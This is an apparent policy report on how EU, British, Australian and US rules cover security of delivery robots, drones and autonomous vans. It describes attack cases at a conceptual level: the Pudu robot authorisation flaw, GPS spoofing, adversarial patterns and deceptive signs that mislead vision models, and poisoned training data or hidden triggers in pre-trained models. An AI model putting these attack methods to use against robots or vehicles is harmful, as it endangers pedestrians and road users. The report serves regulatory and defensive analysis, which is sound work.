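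The label was still not ready in April 2026, two years after the framework, when the FCC appointed a new lead, the ioXt Alliance, to help finalise the programme. Once ready, it will help people choose home cameras, but it will not apply to delivery robots.

### A flaw that a baseline should catch

Delivery robots from the Chinese company Pudu show what a basic security check could achieve. In August 2025, bobdahacker published flaws in the system that controls them. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Hackable restaurant robots could serve sushi… at the attacker's home* (2025), Pudu held 23% of the market for commercial service robots in 2024. Some of its robots travel between floors by lift and have mechanical arms.

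Pudu's system required a valid token, a kind of digital pass, but it did not stop unauthorized users from using administrative functions. An attacker could obtain a token by cross-site scripting, planting code in a web page that a legitimate user then opens. With the token, the attacker could send robots to any location and make them carry out arbitrary commands.

This was an authorisation flaw, the same kind of omission INCIBE described in Yarbo's cloud service. A tester can find it with little more than two accounts, by logging in as one restaurant and trying to move another's robot.

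If the Cyber Resilience Act had applied in full, the flaw would have breached its requirements on access control and on protecting commands against manipulation. Pudu would have been responsible even though the fault was in the cloud and not in the robot, because the control service counts as part of the product. The consumer baselines would not have covered the case, since restaurant robots are not consumer products.

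Pudu's response to the researcher would probably also have breached the Act, which requires makers to have a policy for vulnerability reports and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. The researcher wrote to Pudu's sales, support and technical teams without success, and then to more than 50 staff on 21 August. Nobody replied until the researcher told large customers, including Skylark Holdings, which runs more than 7,000 restaurants in Japan. Pudu then answered within 48 hours.

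The case also counts against self-declaration. Under the Act, Pudu's robots would be unlisted products, so the company that overlooked the missing check would also have certified, in effect, that its own checks were complete. An outside assessor with two test accounts would probably have found the fault in an afternoon.

### What the AI Act adds

None of the thirteen requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act mentions training data or deceptive inputs, but the EU's AI Act deals with both. Article 15, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the latest changes marked, requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against data poisoning (manipulation of the training data), model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components) and adversarial examples (inputs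 designed to make a model err). These attacks correspond closely to the altered model and the misleading sign.

Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, override its decisions and bring it to a safe stop. Articles 14 and 15 set no numerical limits, so an assessor could not tell from Article 14 whether one person may supervise twenty robots, or from Article 15 how many doctored signs a robot may misread.

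These duties do not apply directly to delivery robots or drones. An AI system can be high-risk because of its use, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, or because it performs a safety function in a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of the product laws listed in the AI Act. The full set of high-risk requirements applies to products in Section A of that list, but only a few provisions of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Articles 14 and 15 are not among them.

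Cars and drones have been in Section B from the start. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law from July 2026, moved machinery there too, including pavement robots. Under the same law, an outside assessment that a product needs only because of radio spectrum or interference no longer makes its AI high-risk.

This produces some odd results. For example, if a police drone carried facial recognition software, Article 15 would apply to that software but not to the network that stops the drone from hitting people.

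The amending law also postponed the high-risk rules because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the relevant date generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

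The European Commission must add requirements matching those for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety organisation, notes that manufacturers should then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

The duty for aviation is weaker than the one for machinery. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The Commission could consider them and still adopt different rules, whereas the Machinery Regulation has to reflect them.

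### When compliance with one law counts towards the other

Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act spares makers some duplicate work. A high-risk AI product covered by both that law and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if it meets the thirteen requirements, the maker's processes meet the rules on handling flaws, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendments repeat this rule in the AI Act. Makers must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements.

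On a generous reading, the clause closes the gap between general security and AI security, because its last condition means that meeting the thirteen requirements is not enough. The preamble adds that the risk assessment for such a product should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks, so a conscientious maker would have to address both before relying on the clause.

The safeguards are thin, however. A preamble guides interpretation but does not create duties. The declaration of conformity also provides little evidence, because the Act's template requires little more than the names of the product and the maker, the standards applied and a signature. A maker could write one sentence about Article 15 under "additional information" and do nothing more. The clause works as intended if an outside assessor asks for the tests behind that sentence. When the maker assesses itself, the clause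 is more likely to hide the gap, because the paperwork will show compliance with a rule on adversarial examples even though nobody has tested for it.

For delivery robots, the clause currently has no effect, because it refers to Article 15, which no longer applies to machines directly, and does not mention the requirements that the Commission will add to the Machinery Regulation. According to the preamble, compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act "could facilitate" compliance with the Machinery Regulation's security clauses, but the maker has to show that it does. This is better for pedestrians than automatic recognition, provided that the Commission does not introduce automatic recognition along with the new requirements.

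### Whether a neutral risk assessment already covers AI

The Cyber Resilience Act arguably needs no AI clause. Its requirements are deliberately "technology-neutral" so that new kinds of software do not make them outdated. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which includes a tendency to misread doctored signs. A neural network's weights are data, so the duty to protect data against manipulation covers them. The risk assessment must consider the operating environment, which for a delivery robot includes street signs. On this view, a manufacturer that ignores published attacks on the kind of tracking software it uses has done its risk assessment badly.

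This reading is too broad. If a known weakness to adversarial patterns counts as a known exploitable vulnerability, makers may not sell products that have it, and researchers have found such weaknesses in many kinds of vision network. The Act does limit the term to weaknesses that an adversary could use effectively in practice. That limit would exempt a detector that only a simulated pattern can fool, but not the two commercial drones that crashed into patterned umbrellas. A strict authority would have to keep those drones off the European market until someone found a reliable defence.

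Authorities are unlikely to be that strict, so somebody has to decide how much weakness is acceptable, and for an unlisted product that is the manufacturer. A password check is either present or missing, and a programmer can add a missing one. But a neural network's error rate under attack depends on the attacker's skill, and the Act sets no acceptable rate.

EU legislators do not seem to have settled the matter either. The preamble to the 2026 amendments describes the AI Act as a complement to sectoral product laws because it addresses risks specific to AI, including attacks by third parties. But it also confirms that compliance with the general Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Neutral wording is probably enough to hold a careless maker responsible after an accident, but it gives an assessor little to check beforehand. A technical standard that specified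 which attacks to test and what results are acceptable would help more than another legal clause.

### Rules written for machines and robots

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses the problem more directly, although it is a safety law. Under its clause on corruption, connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard. The maker must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in its software.

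A second clause requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. This wording fits sensor-level attacks better than anything in the Cyber Resilience Act, because it covers attackers who do not gain access or alter any data. Someone who tapes a note to a lamp post to send a robot into the road is making a malicious attempt in the ordinary sense of the words. Whether such an attempt is reasonably foreseeable is debatable, but each published experiment makes it harder for a manufacturer to claim it could not have known.

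The Regulation also has a clause on control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. If machine learning of this kind performs a safety function, the maker needs an outside assessor. That would make the Machinery Regulation stricter than the Cyber Resilience Act for the component that is hardest to check.

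The term "self-evolving" may severely limit what this clause covers. Most people would take it to mean software that keeps learning after sale. The maker of a pavement robot usually trains its network beforehand and installs a fixed version, so it could argue that nothing in the robot evolves. It could also avoid the outside assessment by using a simple distance sensor, instead of the network, to make the robot stop for people. Avoiding the assessment this way would be acceptable, since a simple sensor is far easier to verify.

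Two recent robot standards place limited security obligations on makers of delivery robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the international safety standard for industrial robots, introduced security requirements for cases where an attack could make a robot dangerous. But it excludes service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover pavement robots. China's GB/T 45502-2025 sets general information security requirements for service robots, the category that includes Pudu's machines. GB/T denotes a recommended standard, so Chinese makers do not have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires them to.

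### The four attacks under these rules

The table shows how each rule applies to the four attack cases. The entries for Article 15 describe what the article would add if it applied directly to drones and delivery robots.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, Article 15 | Consumer baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Requires access control and protected commands, including in the maker's cloud service | Requires protection if the attack could create a hazard | Adds little | Address weak passwords, but not commercial robots |
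| False position | Leaves it to the risk assessment | Arguably covers it for robots, as a malicious outside influence | Helps only if the position feeds an AI model | Nothing specific |
| Misleading sign | Leaves it to the risk assessment | Arguably covers it for robots | Names adversarial examples | Nothing specific |
| Altered model | Covers a swapped file; leaves poisoned data to the risk assessment | Requires protection of safety-critical software and data | Names data and model poisoning | Address software integrity only |

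As written, the rules address hijacked control well. Their weakness is that only the maker checks an unlisted product, and Pudu's record shows how much a maker can miss.

GPS spoofing, which gives a device a false position, is harder to fit under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act requires protection of transmitted data against manipulation, but spoofing sends the receiver a false signal without altering the real one, and the ordinary civilian GPS signal carries no signature that would let a receiver recognise an imitation. Encrypting the device's own links therefore does not solve the problem. The maker has to compare the satellite position with the device's other sensors, and no requirement in the Act mentions such a comparison.

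The Machinery Regulation would give an assessor more to check a device against, but it does not apply to aircraft where aviation law covers the same hazards. It is therefore more useful for assessing delivery robots than drones, although drones are probably more exposed.

For the misleading sign, whether the robot satisfies the procedure depends almost entirely on what the maker writes in its risk assessment. The maker might write that strangers could hold up deceptive signs, that this is unlikely, and that a remote operator would step in. This could be enough even if the maker never showed the robot a deceptive sign and the operator was also watching twenty other robots. The authorities could challenge the reasoning, but they would normally see it only if they asked for the documents, which they are most likely to do after someone has been hurt.

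An attacker can alter an AI model by poisoning its training data or by swapping the model file after release. The Act's duty to protect programs and data against unauthorised changes covers a swapped file, but the Act leaves poisoned training data to the risk assessment.

The Act's due diligence duty does little to detect hidden triggers in pre-trained models that a maker buys from a supplier. Its preamble suggests checking whether a component has a CE mark, receives regular security updates and is free of vulnerabilities listed in public databases. A model with a hidden trigger could pass all of these checks. The preamble also suggests additional security tests, but these are unlikely to reveal a trigger that the tester does not already know. The required list of software components does not help either, because it covers what is in the product, which does not include the training data.

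## Security approval for drones

When an aviation authority approves a drone delivery service, it usually approves a particular company to fly a particular drone over a particular area. Security is one part of the operator's case that these flights will be safe, so the security requirements for the same drone can be much stricter over a town than over farmland. If the drone has no aviation certificate, its maker must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

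### From flight plan to assurance level

European law places most parcel drones in the "specific" category, between shop-bought camera drones and aircraft that need full certification. Operators must assess the risk of their flights, usually with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method. Britain kept the EU's drone regulation after Brexit and applies its own version of SORA. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority accepts SORA as one method among others, according to its *Airworthiness cybersecurity of remotely piloted aircraft systems (RPAS)* (2026).

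The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on Cyber Safety Objectives for Specific Category Operations* (2025) sets out the ten steps of SORA. The operator first describes the flights and works out a ground risk class, which rises with the drone's size and speed and with the number of people below. Safety measures such as a parachute can lower this class. A separate air risk class reflects the chance of meeting another aircraft. The two classes determine the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, or SAIL, which runs from I for the lowest risk to VI for the highest.

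The operator must also show how it will keep the drone inside the planned area. The SAIL then determines how strictly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives, which cover the company, the drone's design and maintenance, the radio link and any outside services. If the ground risk is still too high after all the safety measures, the operation needs certification instead.

Suppose the parcel drone flies over a suburb and starts with a ground risk class of 5. Its parachute lowers the class to 4. If the air risk is low, SORA's table gives SAIL III. Without the parachute, the same flight would be SAIL IV.

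Each objective has two parts. Integrity is how far a measure reduces the risk, and assurance is how certain it is that the measure does so. At the low level, the operator usually declares that it has done what the objective requires. At the medium level, it needs documents to prove this, and at the high level, a competent third party must validate those documents.

JARUS has added a Cyber Safety Extension to SORA, and the British guidance is based on it. The table shows some of the requirements that affect the drone and its radio link.

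| Subject | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV | SAIL V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber risk assessment | Operator reviews common threats and declares that it has done so | Formal assessment under an accepted standard, with documents | As for SAIL III | Third party also validates it |
| Satellite positioning | Basic protection, declared | Signal monitoring, jamming detection and use of several satellite systems, with documents | As for SAIL III | Third party also validates it |
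| Encryption of the control link | No requirement | No requirement | Encryption, with documents | Aviation standard, validated by a third party |
| Authentication between drone and control station | Nothing at SAIL I; basic at SAIL II, declared | Basic, declared | Advanced, with documents | Aviation standard, validated by a third party |
| Tests of whether the protections work | No requirement | Operator's own evaluation, with documents | As for SAIL III | Recognised aeronautical standard, validated by a third party |

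By moving the flight from SAIL IV to SAIL III, the parachute removes the requirements to encrypt the control link and to stop an attacker from recording a genuine command and sending it again later. This makes sense for accidents, because a drone that comes down under a parachute is less likely to kill someone. It makes much less sense for an attacker who wants to fly the drone into an airport without letting it fall. The attacker may also be able to interfere with the parachute, and CASA lists unauthorised activation of a parachute among the threats a designer should consider.

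In practice, the gap may be small for a well-built drone. The CAA accepts TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects web traffic, as a way to meet the authentication requirement at SAIL II and III, and TLS also encrypts the messages. But an operator could still comply using an authentication method that leaves commands unencrypted.

### Who checks the parcel drone

At SAIL III, the operator must submit its risk assessment to the authority, which evaluates it before flights begin. No third party has to validate any of the operator's security measures, but the process is still stricter than the self-declaration that the Cyber Resilience Act allows for unlisted products.

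From SAIL IV, a third party must validate the company's security policies and verify its staff training, but it only has to validate the drone's threat protections from SAIL V. An operator at SAIL IV could therefore have an outsider check its training course while relying on its own documents to show that the drone is protected against false satellite signals.

The operator often cannot produce the design evidence itself because it did not write the flight software. The CAA acknowledges that the manufacturer may hold much of the responsibility for secure design, and it encourages operators to get written assurance from a responsible person at each supplier. The operator's application then relies largely on the manufacturer's declaration for evidence about the drone. Britain also plans product certification for drones, which could spare each operator from making the same case for the same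 model.

Drones that need full certification go through a more demanding process. Under EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment*, the applicant has to assess whether any unauthorised electronic interaction with a product's information systems could make the product unsafe. In Australia, CASA expects applicants for a type certificate, the full approval of an aircraft design, to follow the same standards as makers of crewed aircraft.

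SORA is stronger than the Cyber Resilience Act on outside services. Another company's vision-language model that chooses the landing place may fall outside the Act's definition of the product, but under SORA it would be an external service on which the safety of the flight depends. At SAIL III, the operator would need evidence, such as a service agreement, that the provider's cybersecurity is adequate for the whole flight, and would also need a way to monitor the service. At SAIL I and II, a declaration without supporting evidence is enough.

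### The American proposal

The United States has so far allowed flights beyond the operator's sight through individual waivers and exemptions. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, complains in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations* that this case-by-case approach has slowed growth. In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a general rule, Part 108, which drew more than a million comments (FAA, 2025). The FAA reopened the comment period in 2026 with *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but only on right of way and how aircraft signal their position to one another. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026), so its security requirements may still change.

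Part 108 would cover some drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) with their cargo. According to the FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS*, these drones would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer would test the drone against standards agreed by industry groups, set its operating limits and declare that it complies. The FAA would then decide whether to accept the drone's airworthiness on that basis. AUVSI calls this self-declared compliance.

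Section 108.875 of the proposal would require manufacturers to protect a drone's equipment, systems and networks from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", according to *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The proposal does not specify a standard for doing this, but the FAA expects to accept one with requirements similar to those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

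That framework is an odd model for securing a drone because it is meant to help organisations manage cyber risk. The Australian guidance does not cover company-wide security, and CASA mentions the framework only as further reading on that subject. A manufacturer could have an excellent process for identifying risks and responding to incidents without ever testing how its drone handles a false satellite signal. The industry standard that the FAA eventually accepts will therefore matter more than the wording of section 108.875.

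Each operator would also need a written policy for protecting its software, hardware and networks, limiting employees' access to what their jobs require, revoking the access of people who leave, and responding to attacks. It would have to review the policy at least once a year. Under the proposal, limited, lower-risk operations would need a permit, while larger or riskier ones would need a certificate, which involves a thorough FAA review. Package delivery can qualify for a permit, so the parcel company might fly without that review.

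An operator would also have to report certain security incidents to the FAA, including loss of control of a drone, unauthorised access to the operator's aircraft or facilities, and unauthorised access to its networks even if no flight was affected. The report would be due 96 hours after the incident, whether or not the operator has noticed it. If an intruder copies the fleet's passwords on a Monday and the company finds out the following Monday, its report is already three days late. The company may then hesitate to report at all, which would defeat the purpose of the rule. Counting from discovery would avoid this problem, but it would also weaken the incentive to look for incidents.

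A manufacturer would have ten calendar days to report an identified hazard in one of its models. The proposal does not define "hazard", but Crowell & Moring think the FAA could reasonably count security incidents as hazards.

Companies that provide traffic management for drones would also need security policies, and could comply by, for example, getting certified under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. An aviation manufacturers' association objected that the duties do not account for risk, arguing that "not all operations and risks are created equal" (Beard, 2025, *Aviation manufacturing group advocates for risk-based cyber approaches*). SORA does adjust its requirements to risk, but the parachute example shows that a scale designed for accidents can adjust them in the wrong direction.

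### What counts as an unauthorised electronic interaction

"Unauthorised electronic interaction" is aviation's term for a cyberattack, and its scope determines which attacks a manufacturer must defend against under section 108.875. The FAA used the same term in a 2024 proposal for large aeroplanes (Federal Register, 2024), with a definition from RTCA, a US organisation that develops standards for aviation electronics. The definition covers events that could affect an aircraft because someone has accessed, used, disclosed, blocked, disrupted, changed or destroyed information or aircraft system interfaces without authorisation. A note to the definition includes malware and the effects of external systems but excludes physical attacks, such as electromagnetic jamming.

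**Hijacked control** clearly fits the definition. Someone who sends commands with a stolen password is using an aircraft system's interface without authorisation.

**A false position** probably fits as well. A spoofing transmitter is an external system, and the scope of RTCA's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* (2018) expressly includes forged data. Spoofing, unlike jamming, gives the receiver information that its software acts on, so a manufacturer would have a weak argument for treating the two alike as radio attacks from outside the aircraft.

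The exclusion of jamming is harder to defend for drones than for airliners. A drone stops receiving commands whether an attacker floods its control link with messages or blocks it with radio noise, but the definition covers only the first attack, as the blocking of an interface. The exclusion has a practical reason, since cryptography cannot stop radio noise, and the CAA describes jamming as easy for an attacker and difficult for an operator to prevent. But a manufacturer can still design the drone to detect jamming and respond safely. This matters more for a parcel drone, which has only its software to rely on, than for an airliner, whose pilots can fly on without the radio.

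**An altered model** is partly covered. Replacing the model file during an update is an unauthorised change to information. Crowell & Moring also include attacks through the software supply chain, which would cover a model tampered with by a supplier. Poisoned training data is a less clear case because the attacker changes the data before the drone exists, perhaps by posting pictures on a website open to anyone. The effect still reaches the aircraft through its supply chain, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as covered.

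### A printed pattern in front of the camera

The umbrella whose pattern draws a tracking drone towards it is the hardest case. It meets the first part of the definition because someone made the pattern deliberately and it can affect the aircraft. But it is hard to find anything unauthorised. Nobody needs permission to carry an umbrella down the street, and nobody has accessed the drone's computers. The camera records the umbrella accurately, so the attacker has not altered any information either. The error arises inside the neural network, which is running exactly as its weights specify.

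An older version of the definition makes this even harder. It appears in GlobalSpec's description of the European standard ED-202, refers to electronic information and electronic interfaces, and includes only the logical effects of external systems. Ink on fabric is not electronic, and few people would call an umbrella a system.

There is also a reasonable argument that the manufacturer should have to defend against the umbrella. The camera is an interface, because the drone takes in information through it and acts on it. The attacker uses that interface to make the software produce a chosen output, and the effect is logical, since the umbrella does not touch or damage anything. If the attacker displayed the same pattern on a tablet, an electronic system would be sending false information to an aircraft's sensor. It would be strange to require the manufacturer to defend against the tablet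 but not the umbrella.

A sign with words on it fits the definition better than a pattern does. If a drone lands on a roof because it reads "safe landing zone" on a sign there, the sign has worked like a command from someone with no authority to give one. The sign also resembles forged data because it contains a false statement that the attacker wants the drone to accept as true, whereas a pattern that shrinks a tracking box contains no statement.

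The most natural reading of the definition probably excludes printed patterns. A manufacturer could leave them out of its analysis without obviously breaking the rule, and an FAA official who objected would need an interpretation that the text does not clearly support. Sound that shakes a camera mount is even further outside the definition, because it is a physical attack in the ordinary sense.

The safety rules may not cover what the security rules leave out. The chance that a pedestrian happens to carry an optimised pattern is practically zero, so a safety estimate would not include it. The security team may classify an umbrella with such a pattern as a physical attack and the safety team may classify it as a deliberate one, so each can reasonably assume that the other is dealing with it.

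The FAA could close this gap by adding one sentence to its guidance stating that the term includes deliberately deceptive inputs to any sensor. An accepted industry standard could do the same. Either would be better than leaving the meaning unsettled until an accident happens, and the FAA would not have to change the definition used in the rest of aviation.

### British and Australian guidance

Britain and Australia both define the threats more broadly. The British guidance counts hacking, jamming, spoofing and physical access to the drone or its control station as unauthorised access. It describes spoofing as making a false source of information look legitimate. That description fits a fake landing sign well but the umbrella badly, because the umbrella is not disguised as a source of information.

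The British guidance also has a section on machine learning, which lists manipulated or wrongly labelled training data as a threat. It says it is "premature" to offer much more than a thorough assessment of the AI and its training as a remedy, although it does suggest two measures.

One measure is to control or audit where the training data, software and hardware come from, which addresses the right problem. Another is to run the same algorithms on every drone and let only the manufacturer change them. That prevents an operator or intruder from altering the model after delivery, but does not help if the manufacturer trained it on poisoned data. Neither measure protects against a misleading pattern or sign in front of the camera.

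An operator could also dismiss the misleading sign in its risk assessment. The CAA advises operators to ignore implausible scenarios and highly complex chains of events and to plan for a reasonable worst case. This is sensible for a small company with limited time, but it leaves the operator to decide whether a printed sign is implausible. The operator may also tolerate a risk if it records why. A CAA official who has read about the roof-sign experiments could challenge the decision, and would at least see it before the drone flies.

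The British requirement on flight logs may also be less useful than it looks. Operators at SAIL II must record security events but may do so by hand. At SAIL III they must keep electronic logs protected against undetected changes. The requirement does not mention camera images. If an attacker takes the sign down after a drone lands on the wrong roof, a log of positions and commands will show a normal approach and landing.

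The Australian guidance, published in March 2026, is narrower but explains the analysis in more detail. It concentrates on the aircraft, the control station, the links between them and any other equipment that safe control depends on, and leaves out company-wide security. CASA wrote it mainly for operations up to SAIL IV. The guidance offers one way to comply, and applicants may use others.

The designer first lists the drone's functions, such as flight control and positioning, and rates how serious the loss of each would be. The designer then looks for threats in six categories, including spoofing, tampering and denial of service. If losing a function would be hazardous or catastrophic, the designer has to assess each threat to it in detail, provide a remedy and verify that the remedy works. For functions whose loss would be less serious, the designer only has to record the analysis and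 its assumptions.

For the parcel drone, the control link would clearly qualify for detailed assessment. The guidance suggests encryption and secure authentication, with no exception for SAIL III. It also lists spoofing and jamming of satellite signals as threats. Its remedy for spoofing is software that can cope with "rapid or unexpected changes" in position, typically by comparing the satellite signal with motion sensors. That would catch a sudden jump, but not necessarily the gradual drift that the PX4 autopilot accepted in the experiment described earlier.

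A learned detector is easy to overlook in this process. CASA's table of typical drone functions includes the battery, the motors and the parachute but no camera or AI component. The table is only representative, so a careful designer would add them. But the designer rates each function by the consequences of losing it, and a deceived detector keeps running and reports with confidence that an occupied roof is empty. A designer who considered only what would happen if the detector stopped working might conclude that the drone would harmlessly hover and call its operator.

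CASA's definition of spoofing would still cover the misleading sign. It includes deliberately falsified messages or data that trigger inappropriate behaviour, and it does not require the message to arrive by radio. CASA also warns that additional defences make software more complex and its timing less predictable, which can degrade critical functions. A method that needs three AI models to judge each sign, like the one Chang and colleagues tested, would also have to be shown not to degrade critical functions in this way.

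The table compares the three approaches for the parcel drone, assuming SAIL III where the level matters.

| Case | British guidance | Part 108 as proposed | Australian guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked control | Requires authentication and access control; encryption only from SAIL IV | Covers it, but leaves the method to an industry standard | Recommends encryption and authentication of the control link |
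| False position | Requires signal monitoring, jamming detection and several satellite systems | Probably covers spoofing; excludes jamming | Covers spoofing and jamming; suggested remedy suits sudden changes best |
| Misleading sign | Covers false messages in principle; contains no test for them | Probably excludes patterns; may cover written commands | Covers false messages in principle; lists no camera or detector |
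| Altered model | Names manipulated training data; suggests auditing its origin | Covers swapped files and supply-chain attacks; poisoned data is unclear | Covers altered firmware; does not mention training data |

None of the three includes a test of how the drone reacts to a doctored sign. EASA is developing a separate framework for AI in aviation, but it concerns the evidence for the learned component itself. ISO's drone project, ISO 26390, could eventually give authorities a common standard to refer to.

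### Security labels and country of origin

A police force or a delivery company buying drones cannot read every manufacturer's risk assessment, so it may rely on a label or an official list. Some labels and lists are based on tests of the drone, and others on where the drone and its parts come from.

US law now relies heavily on where a drone comes from. The American Security Drone Act, passed in 2023, took full effect on 22 December 2025. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *How Federal Cyber Guidance Is Shaping the UAS/C-UAS Market*, the Act bars federal agencies from buying or operating drones or critical parts from specified foreign entities. Contractors and grant recipients cannot use federal money for them either, which extends the ban to many local police and fire departments. Also on 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added all foreign-made drones and critical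 drone components to its list of equipment it considers a security risk.

Neither measure involves testing a drone. The FCC's listing does not distinguish between countries, so it includes drones from allied countries as well as Chinese ones, however secure their software may be.

Blue UAS and Green UAS combine the two approaches. Blue UAS is a US Defense Department list of drones that military buyers can choose from without vetting each model again. AUVSI runs Green UAS, a similar programme for non-military drones. Both check the origin of critical parts against US defence law and assess the drone's cybersecurity. The cybersecurity assessment could find a missing permission check or an unencrypted link. But neither programme was created to address deceptive signs or poisoned training data, so neither label is evidence that the drone's AI is hard to mislead.

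The case for judging drones by their country of origin is that testing cannot rule out harmful future updates. *UAS Cybersecurity*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that drones made by foreign adversaries may contain vulnerabilities that give officials in those countries access to sensitive information. A tester can examine only the software currently on the drone. The manufacturer can later send an update with a valid digital signature, and the drone will install it because the signature proves that it came from the manufacturer. The signature offers no protection if a government can order the manufacturer to include something harmful. A buyer who distrusts that government therefore has good reason to avoid the drone even if it passed every test.

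The case for testing is that most known faults have nothing to do with a hostile government. A drone assembled in Ohio from American parts, with one password shared across the whole fleet, would satisfy a rule about origin but fail the simplest security test. Origin rules also give manufacturers little reason to improve, because they ban foreign drones and allow domestic ones regardless of how secure they are. They could even make buyers less secure if they force them to replace a drone that researchers have examined for years with one that nobody outside the company has tested.

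The flaws in DJI, Unitree and Pudu products are weak evidence for the origin rules. All three companies are Chinese, but researchers tend to examine the most popular products, and Chinese companies make many of them. A cloud service's failure to check who owns a robot also looks more like carelessness than espionage. The hidden access route in Unitree's robot dog is harder to explain as carelessness, but a thorough technical test might have found that too.

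The right balance between testing a drone and vetting its manufacturer depends on who is likely to attack. A company delivering takeaway meals mainly faces strangers who find ordinary flaws, so testing matters most. An army, or a police force filming a sensitive site, could realistically be attacked by a foreign government, so the manufacturer's independence matters about as much as its code. The British guidance takes a middle position for maintenance equipment and software. It requires reputable suppliers at the lower levels and trusted ones at SAIL V and VI, where a digital signature can help verify that a component is authentic, but it does not exclude any country.

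The European Union is planning its own Trusted Drone label. The label is part of the wider drone security effort behind the EU's February 2026 action plan, which includes a Counter-Drone Centre of Excellence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts counter-drone efforts with €130m funding injection* (2026). The label would be most useful if it showed technical test results and the origin of the parts separately. A buyer worried mainly about hijacking could then check the test results, and one worried about a foreign government could check both. A single mark of trust would not show whether the drone had earned it for its test results or for the origin of its parts.

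## Security approval for road vehicles

Road authorities approve a model of vehicle, whereas aviation authorities usually approve a particular company's flights. Once a model has this "type approval", its maker can sell any number of vehicles built to the same design. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), maintained by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), made security a condition of type approval. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

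A self-driving delivery van needs security approval as a road vehicle. It does much the same job as a pavement robot, but it is heavy and fast enough to kill, and it has to obey road signs that people can easily reach and tamper with.

### How Regulation 155 works

The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, meaning the processes it uses to find, rate and treat security risks. An approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, audits those processes. The processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until the last vehicle of the model is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must report what its monitoring has found at least once a year. If the authority withdraws the certificate, the models that depend on it can lose their approval.

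A company with a good security process can still build an insecure vehicle, so the authority also assesses each model. The Italian Type Approval Authority (2022) assesses the process and the model separately, with a different report form for each. To get a model approved, the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment", treat the risks it finds and test its protections. The authority checks the documents and then tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer ignored any threat in Annex 5, which lists about thirty, including break-ins to the manufacturer's servers, stolen cryptographic keys and tampered updates.

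Security approval for road vehicles is much stricter than the self-declaration that the Cyber Resilience Act accepts for delivery robots. However, the authority tests only a sample, which should focus on the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated as high. The manufacturer's ratings therefore largely determine what the authority tests.

Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain this approval, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A company that supplies the van's driving software cannot get its own approval, so the manufacturer has to identify the risks the supplier introduces and pass security requirements on to it.

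### A threat analysis for a delivery van

Regulation 155 does not prescribe a method for rating risks. Many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for security engineering in road vehicles published in August 2021. It sets out the steps of a threat analysis, which lists assets, attackers and attack paths and rates them by harm and feasibility. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) describes these steps as high-level, and *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles.

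Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) surveyed attacks on vehicle cameras in *SoK*, applied the standard to published experiments and included the scales they used. The same scales can rate an attack in which someone puts printed stickers on a stop sign so that the van's neural network mistakes it for something else.

The analysis begins with an asset, something whose compromise would cause harm. Here the asset is the list of road signs that the van's software has recognised, and the property to protect is the list's integrity. In the damage scenario, the van misses the stop sign, drives into the junction and hits a cyclist.

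The attacker can carry out this attack without touching the van or its computers. They use a copy of the network, or of one that behaves like it, to design a pattern, then print it and stick it on the sign at night. The next van photographs the sign correctly, but its network identifies it as a different sign, so the planning software does not brake.

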